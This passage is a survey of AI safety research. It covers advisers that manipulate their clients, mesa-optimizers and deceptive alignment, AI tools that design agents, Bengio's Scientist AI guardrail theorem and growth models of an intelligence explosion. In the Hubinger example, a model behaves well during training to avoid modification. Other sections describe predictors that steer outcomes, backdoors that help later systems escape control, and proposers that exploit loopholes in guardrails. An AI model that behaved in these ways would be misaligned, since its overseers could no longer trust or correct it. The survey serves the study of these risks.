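Drexler accepts that an adviser trained to get results would learn to manipulate its clients, because advice gets results only if someone follows it. He proposes changing what the adviser is scored on. Let V be the value of the outcome if the client follows the advice, V₀ the value if the client ignores it, and p the probability that the client follows it. An adviser scored on actual results maximises

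pV + (1 − p)V₀

and can raise this by raising p. Drexler would score the adviser on V alone, the result given that the client follows the advice.

Suppose one new training rule would cut training costs by 10%, but looks so strange that engineers have only a 20% chance of adopting it. Another would cut costs by 6% and has a 90% chance of being adopted. If V₀ is zero, the expected savings are 2% and 5.4%, so an adviser scored on actual results recommends the second rule. It would score even better by hiding what is strange about the first rule, because if that raised the chance of adoption to 90%, the expected savings would be 9%. An adviser scored on V recommends the first rule and gains nothing by disguising it.

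Grace had made the same point with a tool that looks for ways to produce paperclips. If it searches for a plan, it ranks a productive plan that sounds terrible above a less productive one that sounds persuasive. If it searches for words to say to someone, it favors persuasive ones. She warned that people might still overlook something perverse in a plan from the first kind of search, but the tool wouldn't have designed the plan to hide it. Drexler likewise holds that avoiding perverse plans depends on the quality of the options and their assessment.

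This answers the worry about manipulation, but only if developers stick to it. A company that rewarded its design system for each proposal that engineers adopted would put p back into the score. Drexler expects competition to have a similar effect, because the most popular advisers may be the ones that tell people what they like to hear.

He breaks design work into stages. One component discusses the user's wishes, another turns them into technical specifications, and a third generates designs and tests them in simulation. Further components screen the results and compare them with rival designs before anyone builds anything. No component has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. People stay involved because they know what they want, and models of human disapproval can discard options with obviously bad side effects.

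Splitting the work among components makes Bostrom's runaway search less likely, since no component controls the whole process. It does less to prevent harm from bad specifications. Drexler acknowledges that a system can give people what they think they want and still cause enormous problems.

Drexler also admits that services might together develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors", and that avoiding this needs further study. For example, one service might propose training rules, another might score them, and a library might store the winners for later proposals to build on. None of these has a lasting goal. After thousands of rounds, though, the library will contain rules selected for scoring well, and some may do so by exploiting flaws in the scoring service. Drexler recommends studying such systems both as engineered designs and as possible agents, because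 he sees no sharp line between the two.

### When the design is a program

Drexler's stages suit a bridge or an engine, which does nothing until people build it and then behaves mostly as expected. An algorithm is a design that acts when someone runs it. If the algorithm is a training rule, running it produces a trained model, another program that nobody has designed in detail.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the best-known account of how that second program could go wrong. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that compares possible moves is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

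Training is an optimizer too, since it searches for parameters that give good results. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call the criterion it uses to score models the base objective. Sometimes the model it finds is itself an optimizer with its own objective. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and its objective the mesa-objective. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced brains that pursue other things, such as food and friendship. People who decide not to have children are following their own objectives rather than evolution's.

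An AI that designs training rules adds a level above this. The paper's term for such an AI is a meta-optimizer, a system whose task is to produce a good base optimizer. Goals could therefore appear two steps from the tool, in a model trained by a rule the tool designed.

Training might favour a model that searches because it can't prepare the model for everything. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple formula. Suppose training has a total effort P to spend and the model will face N kinds of problem, each needing a different approach. Giving the model the ability to do an amount x of searching for itself costs f(x). The rest of the effort goes into preparing it for the N kinds of problem, so the total applied to each is

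(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose one more unit of search, x, takes 100 units of training effort. With 10 kinds of problem, using those 100 units for preparation instead would give each kind 10 units, which is much better than one unit of search. With 1,000 kinds, preparation would give each only a tenth of a unit, so search would be better. The model leaves out a lot, as Hubinger and colleagues say, but it explains why varied tasks would encourage mesa-optimizers. They suggest narrow services like Drexler's as one way to reduce the risk. They also note that a system designing architectures for many problems at once may favour compact, general solutions, and a search procedure is often the most compact.

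A mesa-optimizer is a problem only if it has the wrong objective, but training can't always rule that out. A model is scored only on its behaviour on the training problems, where different objectives can produce the same behaviour. If every door in the training mazes is red, a model that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will score equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the model that seeks red things will competently navigate to the furniture.

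Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a model that understands that its objective differs from the training objective and conceals this, which they call deceptive alignment. They give three conditions for it: the model's objective must extend beyond the next change to its parameters, it must know roughly what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. In their example, a robot wants to reach corner B of a grid, while training rewards corner A. The robot makes five trips, and training can correct it only after the first two. If it goes to B at once, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its objective and can visit B on the remaining three trips, so good behaviour in training is no evidence of a good objective.

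This was still theoretical in 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues thought that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody understood well what would produce them. Since then, developers have begun to train agents deliberately, so a trained model that pursues goals would no longer be surprising. It is still hard to infer a model's goals from its behaviour.

### Asking a tool for the best training rule

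A company might ask its tool for the training rule that produces the most capable model from a fixed amount of computing power. In this example, the tool works exactly as Karnofsky hoped. It has no goals, reports its results honestly and stops when it has answered.

The evaluator scores each candidate rule by training a small model with it and testing that model on thousands of varied problems. The winning rule rewards models for their results over a long series of problems instead of one problem at a time, which teaches them to plan ahead. Engineers read the rule, find it short and sensible, and use it to train a large model. The large model turns out to be an agent that plans towards a goal nobody chose, which happened to go along with high scores in training. The small models may have had the same flaw but been too weak for anyone to notice.

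The tool still affected the world only through its output, but that output was a rule for making an agent, and the agent can affect the world through any channel its users give it. The evaluator had also been running models trained with the candidate rules throughout the search, before anyone saw the winning rule. The evaluator therefore needed to be contained as well as the tool.

The engineers had a formal veto over the rule but no good reason to use it. They knew that the rule was short and scored well, but they could not have predicted from either fact what goals the large model would have.

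Inspection failed for a related reason. The harmful part was in parameters that didn't exist when people approved the training rule. People can read such a rule, and with Muon they can even work out what its formula does to each update, but they can't deduce from this what goals a model will have at the end of training.

The tool had no standing goal, but this did not protect anyone from the goal of the model it designed. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a base optimizer's safety properties may not carry over to what it produces, and the same applies to a tool that designs a model. The model also kept running after the tool had answered its query, for as long as people found the model useful.

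All five properties held for the tool, but they didn't extend to the model, which was the dangerous part. The company could also put the model in a tool role, and the outside controls would then apply to it. But the model would still have a goal that nobody chose, and its answers might serve that goal.

A human researcher could have invented the same rule, with the same result. The danger comes from training powerful models by methods whose effects nobody can predict, and keeping the AI in a tool role doesn't address it. An AI that designs rules could still make the danger worse, because it can try far more candidates than people can study and picks them by score alone. It may pick rules that people wouldn't have thought of and don't fully understand.

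The tool role works much better for object-level designs, such as faster kernels, than for training rules or search methods. A faster kernel has to produce the same numbers as the old one, apart from rounding errors. Engineers can test this on many inputs and can sometimes prove it, so they have good evidence for deciding whether to veto the kernel. A training rule has no such specification, because developers use it to get a model that does things they couldn't program. A new search method is even harder to judge, because its effects depend on training rules it hasn't found yet.

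Developers can reduce the risk by judging the trained models as well as the rule. They could test models in situations where likely wrong goals would produce different behaviour, such as a maze with blue doors. They could also keep each model's training tasks narrow, or select models partly on their internal workings. Hubinger and colleagues discuss such methods and find limits to each. A deceptive model might detect the tests, and in 2019 the techniques for reading a network's internals were too weak to guide selection. Narrow tasks would also sacrifice some of the generality the company wanted.

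### Proposals to limit AI to tools

If AI tools can produce agents, a rule that covers only the AI doing the designing would not restrict those agents. The most detailed current proposal for keeping AI to tools, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), covers all advanced systems. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and sees the main danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would let developers build systems that are strong in one or two of these, with stricter requirements for two, but would allow all three only if developers could show that the system was safe and controllable.

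Aguirre would back this up with legal liability and limits on computing power. He proposes a cap of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. This scheme would allow a narrow, supervised AI that designs training rules. It could stop the agent in the example above, either for combining the three qualities or for exceeding a cap, even though nobody had meant to build an agent.

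Supporters of such limits argue that people would give up little. A commenter on the forum post *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* agreed with its case for narrow AI, saying that safe narrow systems could deliver almost every specific benefit people expect from AGI, from regenerative medicine to better geoengineering. Bostrom had earlier doubted that narrow software could do so much, because he thought there were too many useful tasks to write a special program for each, and that many would have changed before the programmers finished. Language models have weakened this objection, since one model can take on many narrow jobs, but such a model is a general system rather than a narrow one.

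Other critics expect someone to build agents regardless. One of Karnofsky's readers compared a policy of sticking to tools with asking physicists before 1945 to work on something less destructive than the atomic bomb. Another replied that, as far as anyone knows, no country has built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to maximise fallout. The first reader answered that nobody is tempted to build a weapon that can only destroy, whereas AI promises enormous benefits. The temptation to build agents therefore depends largely on whether tools can supply most of those benefits. In the discussion of Grace's notes, someone asked whether anything short of an enforced treaty could stop the move from tools to agents. Someone replied that tools might have to suffice for only ten years or so, which makes a treaty look less hopeless.

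Enforcement would also need a workable definition, which is hard to write because, as Drexler points out, no sharp line separates services from agents. A developer can also turn a permitted model into an agent just by changing its scaffold. Computing power is much easier to measure, which is a good reason to cap it, but a cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If a permitted tool finds a training rule that needs a tenth of the computation, a developer can stay under Aguirre's limit and train a model that would once have taken 10²⁸ operations. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and they could do so in time only if developers told them what their tools had found.

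## A mathematical safety argument for an AI with no stake in outcomes

Approval steps and network limits can confine an AI that has a hidden goal, but they can't remove the goal. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, wants to stop such goals from forming during training. He proposes Scientist AI, which would predict how the world works and have no stake in the effects of its predictions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said this is especially important when AI does AI research. Companies plan to rely on AI for code and algorithms too complicated for people to read in full, and a deceptive AI could plant backdoors that help later systems escape control.

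### The 2025 design

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the design without equations. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data. An inference machine, which keeps no memory of earlier questions, then weighs those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

In their view, an AI is a dangerous agent only if it combines intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals, meaning preferences between outcomes. Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to return probabilities. From the start, they suggested using it to help scientists, to check what less trustworthy agents propose to do, and to help build more capable AI. They acknowledged that a user could turn it into an agent by adding a suitable scaffold.

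A commenter on the forum post that announced *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected that the line between agents and predictors is much less sharp than the paper suggests, since a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest. Another commenter argued that training a system on a company's share price, over years of rapid decisions, would almost certainly produce an agent, while scoring a system directly on its answers would be much less likely to do so. The mathematical version of the proposal also depends on how the AI learns.

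### Marking claims, predicting and withholding

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, analyse a system with three stages.

The first stage labels the training data. A language model trained to continue text learns to imitate the people who wrote it, and may pick up their goals along with their knowledge. Scientist AI would instead record most text as a "communication act", the fact that a particular source made a particular claim on a particular date. Only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs would be recorded as facts. A forum post claiming that a training rule is 20% faster would be a communication act, while the log of a timed training run would be a fact.

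The second stage trains a predictor, Q, to estimate the probability that a statement y is true in a context x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is the labelled data and P₀, the prior, gives the probabilities before anyone looks at the data. The prior favours explanations with short descriptions. Suppose it gives a training rule a 20% chance of being faster, and that enthusiastic posts about the rule would appear with probability 0.9 if it is faster and 0.3 if it isn't. Once the posts appear, the posterior is (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43%. A model that imitated the posts would simply call the rule faster.

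The predictor learns to give such answers by assigning probabilities to statements that could account for a post. Another component, the Explainer, proposes these statements, which must include the claim itself and might also include, for example, that all the posters copied the same faulty test. Training favours probabilities that explain the data well, and the training loss, J(Q), is zero only if the predictor matches the posterior on every query.

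In the third stage, a check that Bengio and colleagues call the guardrail determines whether the system releases an answer. Ordinary code gets two probabilities of a specified harm, H, from the predictor, one if the system releases the answer and one if it withholds it. The code converts both to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more. Going from a 1% to a 2% chance of harm raises the log-odds by about 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. People choose both the harm and the threshold.

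### What consequence-invariance rules out

A predictor can be accurate and still steer events, because some predictions make themselves true. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a value that moves one step left or right along a line. The chance that it moves right equals whatever probability the predictor publishes for that move, as long as the published probability is between 1/4 and 3/4. A predictor could announce 3/4 whenever the value is below +5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. Every announcement would be correct, and the value would drift to +5 and stay near it.

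Consequence-invariance is meant to ensure that training does not select for a predictor like this. It requires that training never favour a predictor for the effects of its deployed predictions. This applies to the loss, the parameter updates and the choice among saved versions of the model. Training may penalise the predictor for misjudging how likely a harm is, even a harm its own answer would cause, but not for causing the harm.

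The formal definition uses relabellings of the future. Let σ be a relabelling that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probability of every event, and let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the relabelled one. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

J(σQ) = J(Q) and Pr(σQ → σQ′) = Pr(Q → Q′)

where the arrow stands for one training step. In words, swapping equally likely futures makes no difference to how training scores or changes a predictor. If training favoured a predictor for bringing about one future, swapping that future with an equally likely one would change the score.

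In the example of the line, σ can swap left and right. A predictor that this swap leaves unchanged must treat −3 as the mirror image of +3. The predictor that steers towards +5 fails this test because it pushes right at both points, but one that steers towards 0 passes because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the predictor's queries can express, which they don't analyse. Few real outcomes have such an obvious mirror image, so it is unclear how well the formal property would protect against, say, a preference for more computing power. The researchers also leave open exactly how the property relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences, which a developer can at least check by reading the training code.

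The rule excludes rewarding an AI for the accuracy of its future predictions, which is one obvious way to build an oracle. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that such an AI could earn more reward by lying now to get more computing power, or by making the world easier to predict. Scientist AI would learn only from how well it explains existing data.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

With enough computing power, the predictor would match the posterior, and the system would be safe if the guardrail worked well with a perfect predictor. Real training stops short of that, so Bengio and colleagues also need to show that an imperfect predictor is unlikely to be dangerous. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, over the whole deployment, by more than a set limit compared with withholding every answer. Their main result, Theorem 5.26, is

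Pr(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are sorted into narrow bands by their loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. C is an upper limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. After training, the dangerous share of every band is therefore at most C × R, so the dangerous share overall is too.

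The hard part is showing that C × R is small. The case for a small R is that the harms in question require many coordinated errors. The predictor would have to judge many harmful answers safe while staying accurate enough elsewhere to remain in its band. Suppose a harm requires six particular errors and 1% of the predictors in a band make each one. If the errors are independent, one predictor in a trillion (0.01⁶) makes all six. Even if training multiplied this share by 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues give a more extreme example, a chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail failed 100 times for each of them. Under the same assumptions, the share is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

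Errors can have a common cause, though. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 underestimates every danger that involves computer code, and this flaw produces all six errors. R is then at least 1/1,000. If C is still 1,000, the bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing. The theorem remains true, because it doesn't assume that the errors are independent.

An appendix to the paper replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It treats a predictor's errors as a vector with one coordinate for each query, and all the vectors in a band are assumed to have the same length. If the harm depends on 10 coordinates out of 1,000, a vector pointing in a random direction has on average 1% of its squared length in those 10. By the appendix's formula, the chance that it has 10% or more is below 10⁻³¹. But the errors of real networks may not point in random directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge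 that if harmful errors barely affect the loss, a band can contain many predictors that make them, so they require training to give safety questions a minimum weight.

Consequence-invariance matters mainly for C. Without a signal that points towards harm, they argue, training could favour dangerous predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as accuracy. This is plausible, but the theorem requires only that C be finite. If R were 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ and one trained predictor in 1,000 were dangerous, C could be 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁷ and the theorem would still hold.

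Random networks are also poor evidence about trained ones. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network could achieve only by incredible luck. But very few random networks are accurate, so nobody can simply sample the accurate ones and count how many are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

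### Exclusions and objections

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The case addresses the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals, but does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

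The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, which is a large exclusion. It defines danger using the posterior's estimate of harm, and that estimate can be wrong. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a predictor can match the posterior perfectly and still release an answer that causes a disaster. Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk within the limit if the predictor were perfect. Checking each answer doesn't ensure this, because many small risks can add up to a large one.

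The data-labelling stage so far has requirements but no complete algorithm that meets them. The guarantee also requires training from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing language model would be much cheaper but would lose the guarantee, though Bengio told 80,000 Hours it might still work well enough to be worth doing.

A network's internal beliefs may also differ from its answers. Researchers call the problem of getting at those beliefs "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The Explainer helps by writing reasons as sentences that people can read and the predictor must assign probabilities to. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that people could trust such a system's confident answers, although it might not reveal everything it knew. Bengio and colleagues concede that beliefs no sentence can express could stay hidden. They reply that a mesa-optimizer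 inside the predictor could do serious harm only by making the coordinated errors they expect to be rare. This reply depends on their argument that C × R is small.

The forum commenter who had raised the chess example suggested that a predictor could secretly influence outcomes without giving false answers. Several world models might fit the data equally well, and a superintelligent predictor could pick the one whose answers had the effects it preferred. The exact posterior would average over those models, but a real network only approximates the posterior.

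The blog post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* repeats the objection that a tool might recommend building an agent. It also argues that an AI can't work out cause and effect without making assumptions or taking actions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects. This second objection is weaker in algorithm design, where the logs already record experiments in which someone changed a script and measured the result. A predictor can learn from experiments that people or other programs chose. Bengio adds that it can estimate which new experiment would be most informative and leave the surrounding code to run it.

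### Using the predictor to design algorithms

Algorithm design suits Scientist AI better than most subjects do, because programs produce exact outputs that can go into the data as facts. In the speedrun, developers could train a predictor on the logs of past runs and use it to estimate how likely a new script is to reach a loss of 3.28 within 80 seconds. If they fix the data in advance and judge the predictor only by how well it explains them, they follow the rule against rewarding consequences, and the predictor would gain nothing from a design's success.

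Such a predictor could still approve a training rule that produces a harmful agent. There may be very little data on what goals a new rule gives to models, so an honest predictor's estimates would be uncertain. The guardrail might block most new rules, including harmless ones, if its threshold is strict, or release the harmful rule if its threshold is loose. The theorem does not protect against that release, because it would be an honest mistake.

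The system also needs something to propose designs. A fixed search loop could generate scripts, use the predictor to rate them and keep the best. The loop doesn't alter the predictor's training, so the predictor keeps the property. But the loop chooses designs for their expected results. Bengio and colleagues allow the surrounding code to take consequences into account if its criteria are explicit and people can audit them. They accept that the complete system may then be an agent, and leave its safety to later work.

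Searching also makes honest mistakes more dangerous. Scattered errors rarely combine by chance to cause serious harm, but a search keeps whatever scores well, including designs that the predictor has misjudged. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one in every 1,000 harmful designs. A loop that submits 10,000 of them will get about 10 through.

The risk grows if the component that proposes designs learns from the guardrail's rejections. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a goal-seeking system trained separately from the guardrail might find loopholes in it, and that a fully adversarial contest between them would be hopeless. He wants to train the two together and keep the goal-seeking system from exploiting questions the guardrail is uncertain about. He says similar mathematics would support this design, but the 2026 theorem covers only the predictor.

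Search loops for algorithms also learn from measured results. Whether this breaks consequence-invariance depends on how the results enter training.

| What developers do with the measured results | Does the training follow the rule? |
|---|---|
| Add them as facts to a larger dataset and train the next predictor on it | Yes |
| Include them in the next question, leaving the predictor's parameters alone | Yes |
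| Reward the predictor because its designs scored well | No |
| Keep the saved version whose designs scored best | No |
| Use the scores to reward a separate model that proposes designs | Yes for the predictor, no for the proposer |

If the predictor predicts that a script will take 80 seconds and it takes 84, developers can add the result to the training data for the next predictor. That predictor learns to give longer estimates for such scripts, and nobody has rewarded either predictor for making a script fast.

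Even with this permitted method, each predictor's ratings influence which designs people test, and so which data the next predictor learns from. The theorem covers one training run on a fixed dataset, and Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has chosen the data to steer the outcome. A company could also try several training recipes and keep the one whose predictors led to the best algorithms. It would then be selecting predictors for their consequences, even if every run followed the rule.

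The language models that now search for algorithms don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their developers train them to imitate text and then reward them for results. A Scientist AI predictor could still check their proposals. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an agent that proposes a software patch while the predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Separate software also limits the agent's permissions and monitors its actions, and people can review doubtful cases. Developers could use the same arrangement for a new training script and compare the predictor's forecasts with the evaluator's measurements.

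## Growth models of AI that improves its own algorithms

Checking each new algorithm takes time, and how much that delay matters depends on how fast the research would go without it. Economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate that speed with growth models, equations that relate the effort put into a technology to how fast it improves. They want to know whether progress would keep accelerating if AI did AI research, or speed up at first and then slow down.

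### The feedback loop

If AI systems could do all the work of AI research, better software would let a fixed number of chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. Those researchers would improve the software further, which would supply still more research labour. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this loop could make AI progress accelerate without any new hardware.

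It might also fizzle out, because the easiest ideas tend to go first. Let S be the level of software, scaled so that doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much research. Let L be the amount of research labour. The usual equation, which economists first applied to technology in general, is

dS/dt = a L^λ S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed of improvement, and a is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers raises that speed. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed when λ = 1, while a smaller λ means they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

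If AI does all the research, L is proportional to S, so the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually compare the two using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

For example, suppose λ = 1 and r = 1.2. Doubling the software then requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before. But the previous doubling of software also doubled the labour, so each doubling takes only 89% as long as the one before, and the growth rate is about 12% higher.

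| r | Work for the next doubling, compared with the last | Labour available | Time needed | Change in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 2 times | 1.19 times | 16% lower |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | The same | None |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 2 times | 0.89 times | 12% higher |

At r = 1, the work needed for each doubling grows as fast as the labour available to do it, so progress continues at a steady rate. Above 1, the labour grows faster than the work, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. Below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

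The percentages also depend on λ. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ(1 − 1/r)). If λ is 0.3 instead of 1, an r of 1.2 raises the growth rate by only 3.5% per doubling, and an r of 0.8 lowers it by 5%. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ strongly affects how quickly.

Taken literally, the model implies that software reaches infinity in a finite time if r stays above 1. With r = 1.2, λ = 1 and a first doubling of six months, successive doublings take 6, 5.3, 4.8 months and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to about 4.6 years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this, since some limit would intervene first. He points out that research proceeds in rounds, such as training a new model and putting it to work. If rounds have a minimum length, only a finite number fit before any given date,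 so software stays finite. It can still grow faster than any exponential, because each round may bring a bigger gain than the last.

### Estimating r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. They usually measure software by training efficiency, meaning how much less computation it takes to train a model to the same performance. Eth and Davidson collected such measurements from several fields. Training efficiency doubled about every 16 months for image recognition between 2012 and 2019, and about every 8 months for language models between 2012 and 2023. But in a survey of algorithms of all kinds, almost half the families had hardly improved over several decades.

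Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives the most detailed estimate of r. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, started from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. It then adjusted this figure for how automated research would differ.

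| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start with computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count more capable AI as well as more copies | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run, such as better scaffolds | 4 |
| Stop the growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Stop the growth in the scale of hardware, which had opened up new easy gains | 1.7 |
| Allow for ideas getting harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

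Forethought set its range for r at 0.4 to 3.6 by dividing and multiplying 1.2 by three. It spread probability evenly across this range on a log scale, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1.

Most of these steps are judgements, and the answer is sensitive to them. Forethought reduced r by a quarter to account for computing power no longer growing. One reason it didn't cut r further was that even while computing power was growing, developers could not run more experiments near the size of their largest models, because those models grew too. But elsewhere in the same model, Forethought attributes half of software progress to labour and half to computing power, so halving r at this step would also be reasonable. With the other steps unchanged, that would lower the final median to about 0.8, below the dividing line.

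The other important number is how much research would speed up at the moment AI took it over. Forethought imagined replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, or 900 times as much labour, and estimated the speed-up in several ways. In one survey, five AI researchers' overall answers implied roughly tenfold faster software progress, but their estimates of each source of speed-up implied 28-fold. A calculation from another survey, on how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of the computing power, gave 21-fold. The growth equation gave 15-fold, because Forethought expects 30 times as many researchers to speed up progress only 2.8 times and 30 times faster thinking to speed it up 5.5 times. Forethought chose a deliberately low range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. It also warned that earlier AI systems may already have made some of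 the easy gains.

Forethought ran simulations with these ranges and found a chance of about 60% that AI would make more than three years of progress in one year, and about 20% that it would make more than ten. It assumed that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches a ceiling, somewhere between a million and ten million billion times as efficient as the software that exists when AI takes over the research. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after about a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, so the median case is a large jump, a brief acceleration and a long slowdown. The simulations exclude any pause for people to understand the results or check that they are safe, so they estimate the speed that a developer would partly give up by keeping its AI in a tool role.

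In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report higher central estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI, although the uncertainty ranges for two of the fields extend well below 1. They calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. This calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Most growth models assume that it less than doubles the pace, because researchers get in each other's way. With the same r but a λ of 0.3, the tenfold increase would take about 40 doublings instead of nine, and about six years. The shorter forecast is possible, but it depends on the high λ as well as on r.

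### More researchers or better ones

All these estimates convert AI's abilities into a number of researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, which determines how much research the chips can do, from capability, which determines how many kinds of research task AI can do at all. An intelligence explosion needs returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit progress. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour spreads over more tasks.

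Tadepalli estimated returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide uncertainty on both, and an explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. The capability estimate extrapolates the length of task that AI can complete, and assumes that very long research tasks become rarer in a regular way. Still, the result is useful because it suggests that greater capability may not be enough for an explosion, since a very capable system might run too slowly or expensively to do much research.

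Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked for evidence that the loop already sustains itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. On past trends, each extra point takes about 15% more training efficiency, and each 1% more efficiency has taken about 1% more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each point makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. This is about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that estimate is probably too high. But the latest points could have raised productivity by much more than the average, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

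### Computing power as a second input

Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If they had a thousand times as much labour and no more chips, they could design experiments more carefully and stop bad ones sooner, but they might still spend most of their time waiting for results.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, companies that minimize costs will use about σ% more computing power per researcher. The two inputs are good substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve.

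Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the limit with a standard formula:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. If σ is about 0.83, ρ is −0.2. As L grows without limit while K stays at 1, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero and Y approaches (½)^(−5), which is 32. An unlimited supply of AI researchers would therefore make progress only about 30 times faster. A thousand times as much labour would make it about 10 times faster, and a million times as much would make it about 24 times faster. If σ were 0.7, an estimate from American manufacturing, the limit would be about 5 times.

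A ceiling of 30 would still allow very rapid progress for a while. But once the pace nears the ceiling, better software adds almost no useful labour, while ideas keep getting harder to find. Progress then slows, even if r would have been above 1 with plenty of chips.

Forethought doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. They come from fairly small changes in the number of workers, and don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would leave the early stages of an explosion mostly unaffected. It still gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

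Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research directly. They collected data on staff numbers, wages and the cost of computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, one per company per year. They then checked how each company's mix of staff and computing power changed with relative prices.

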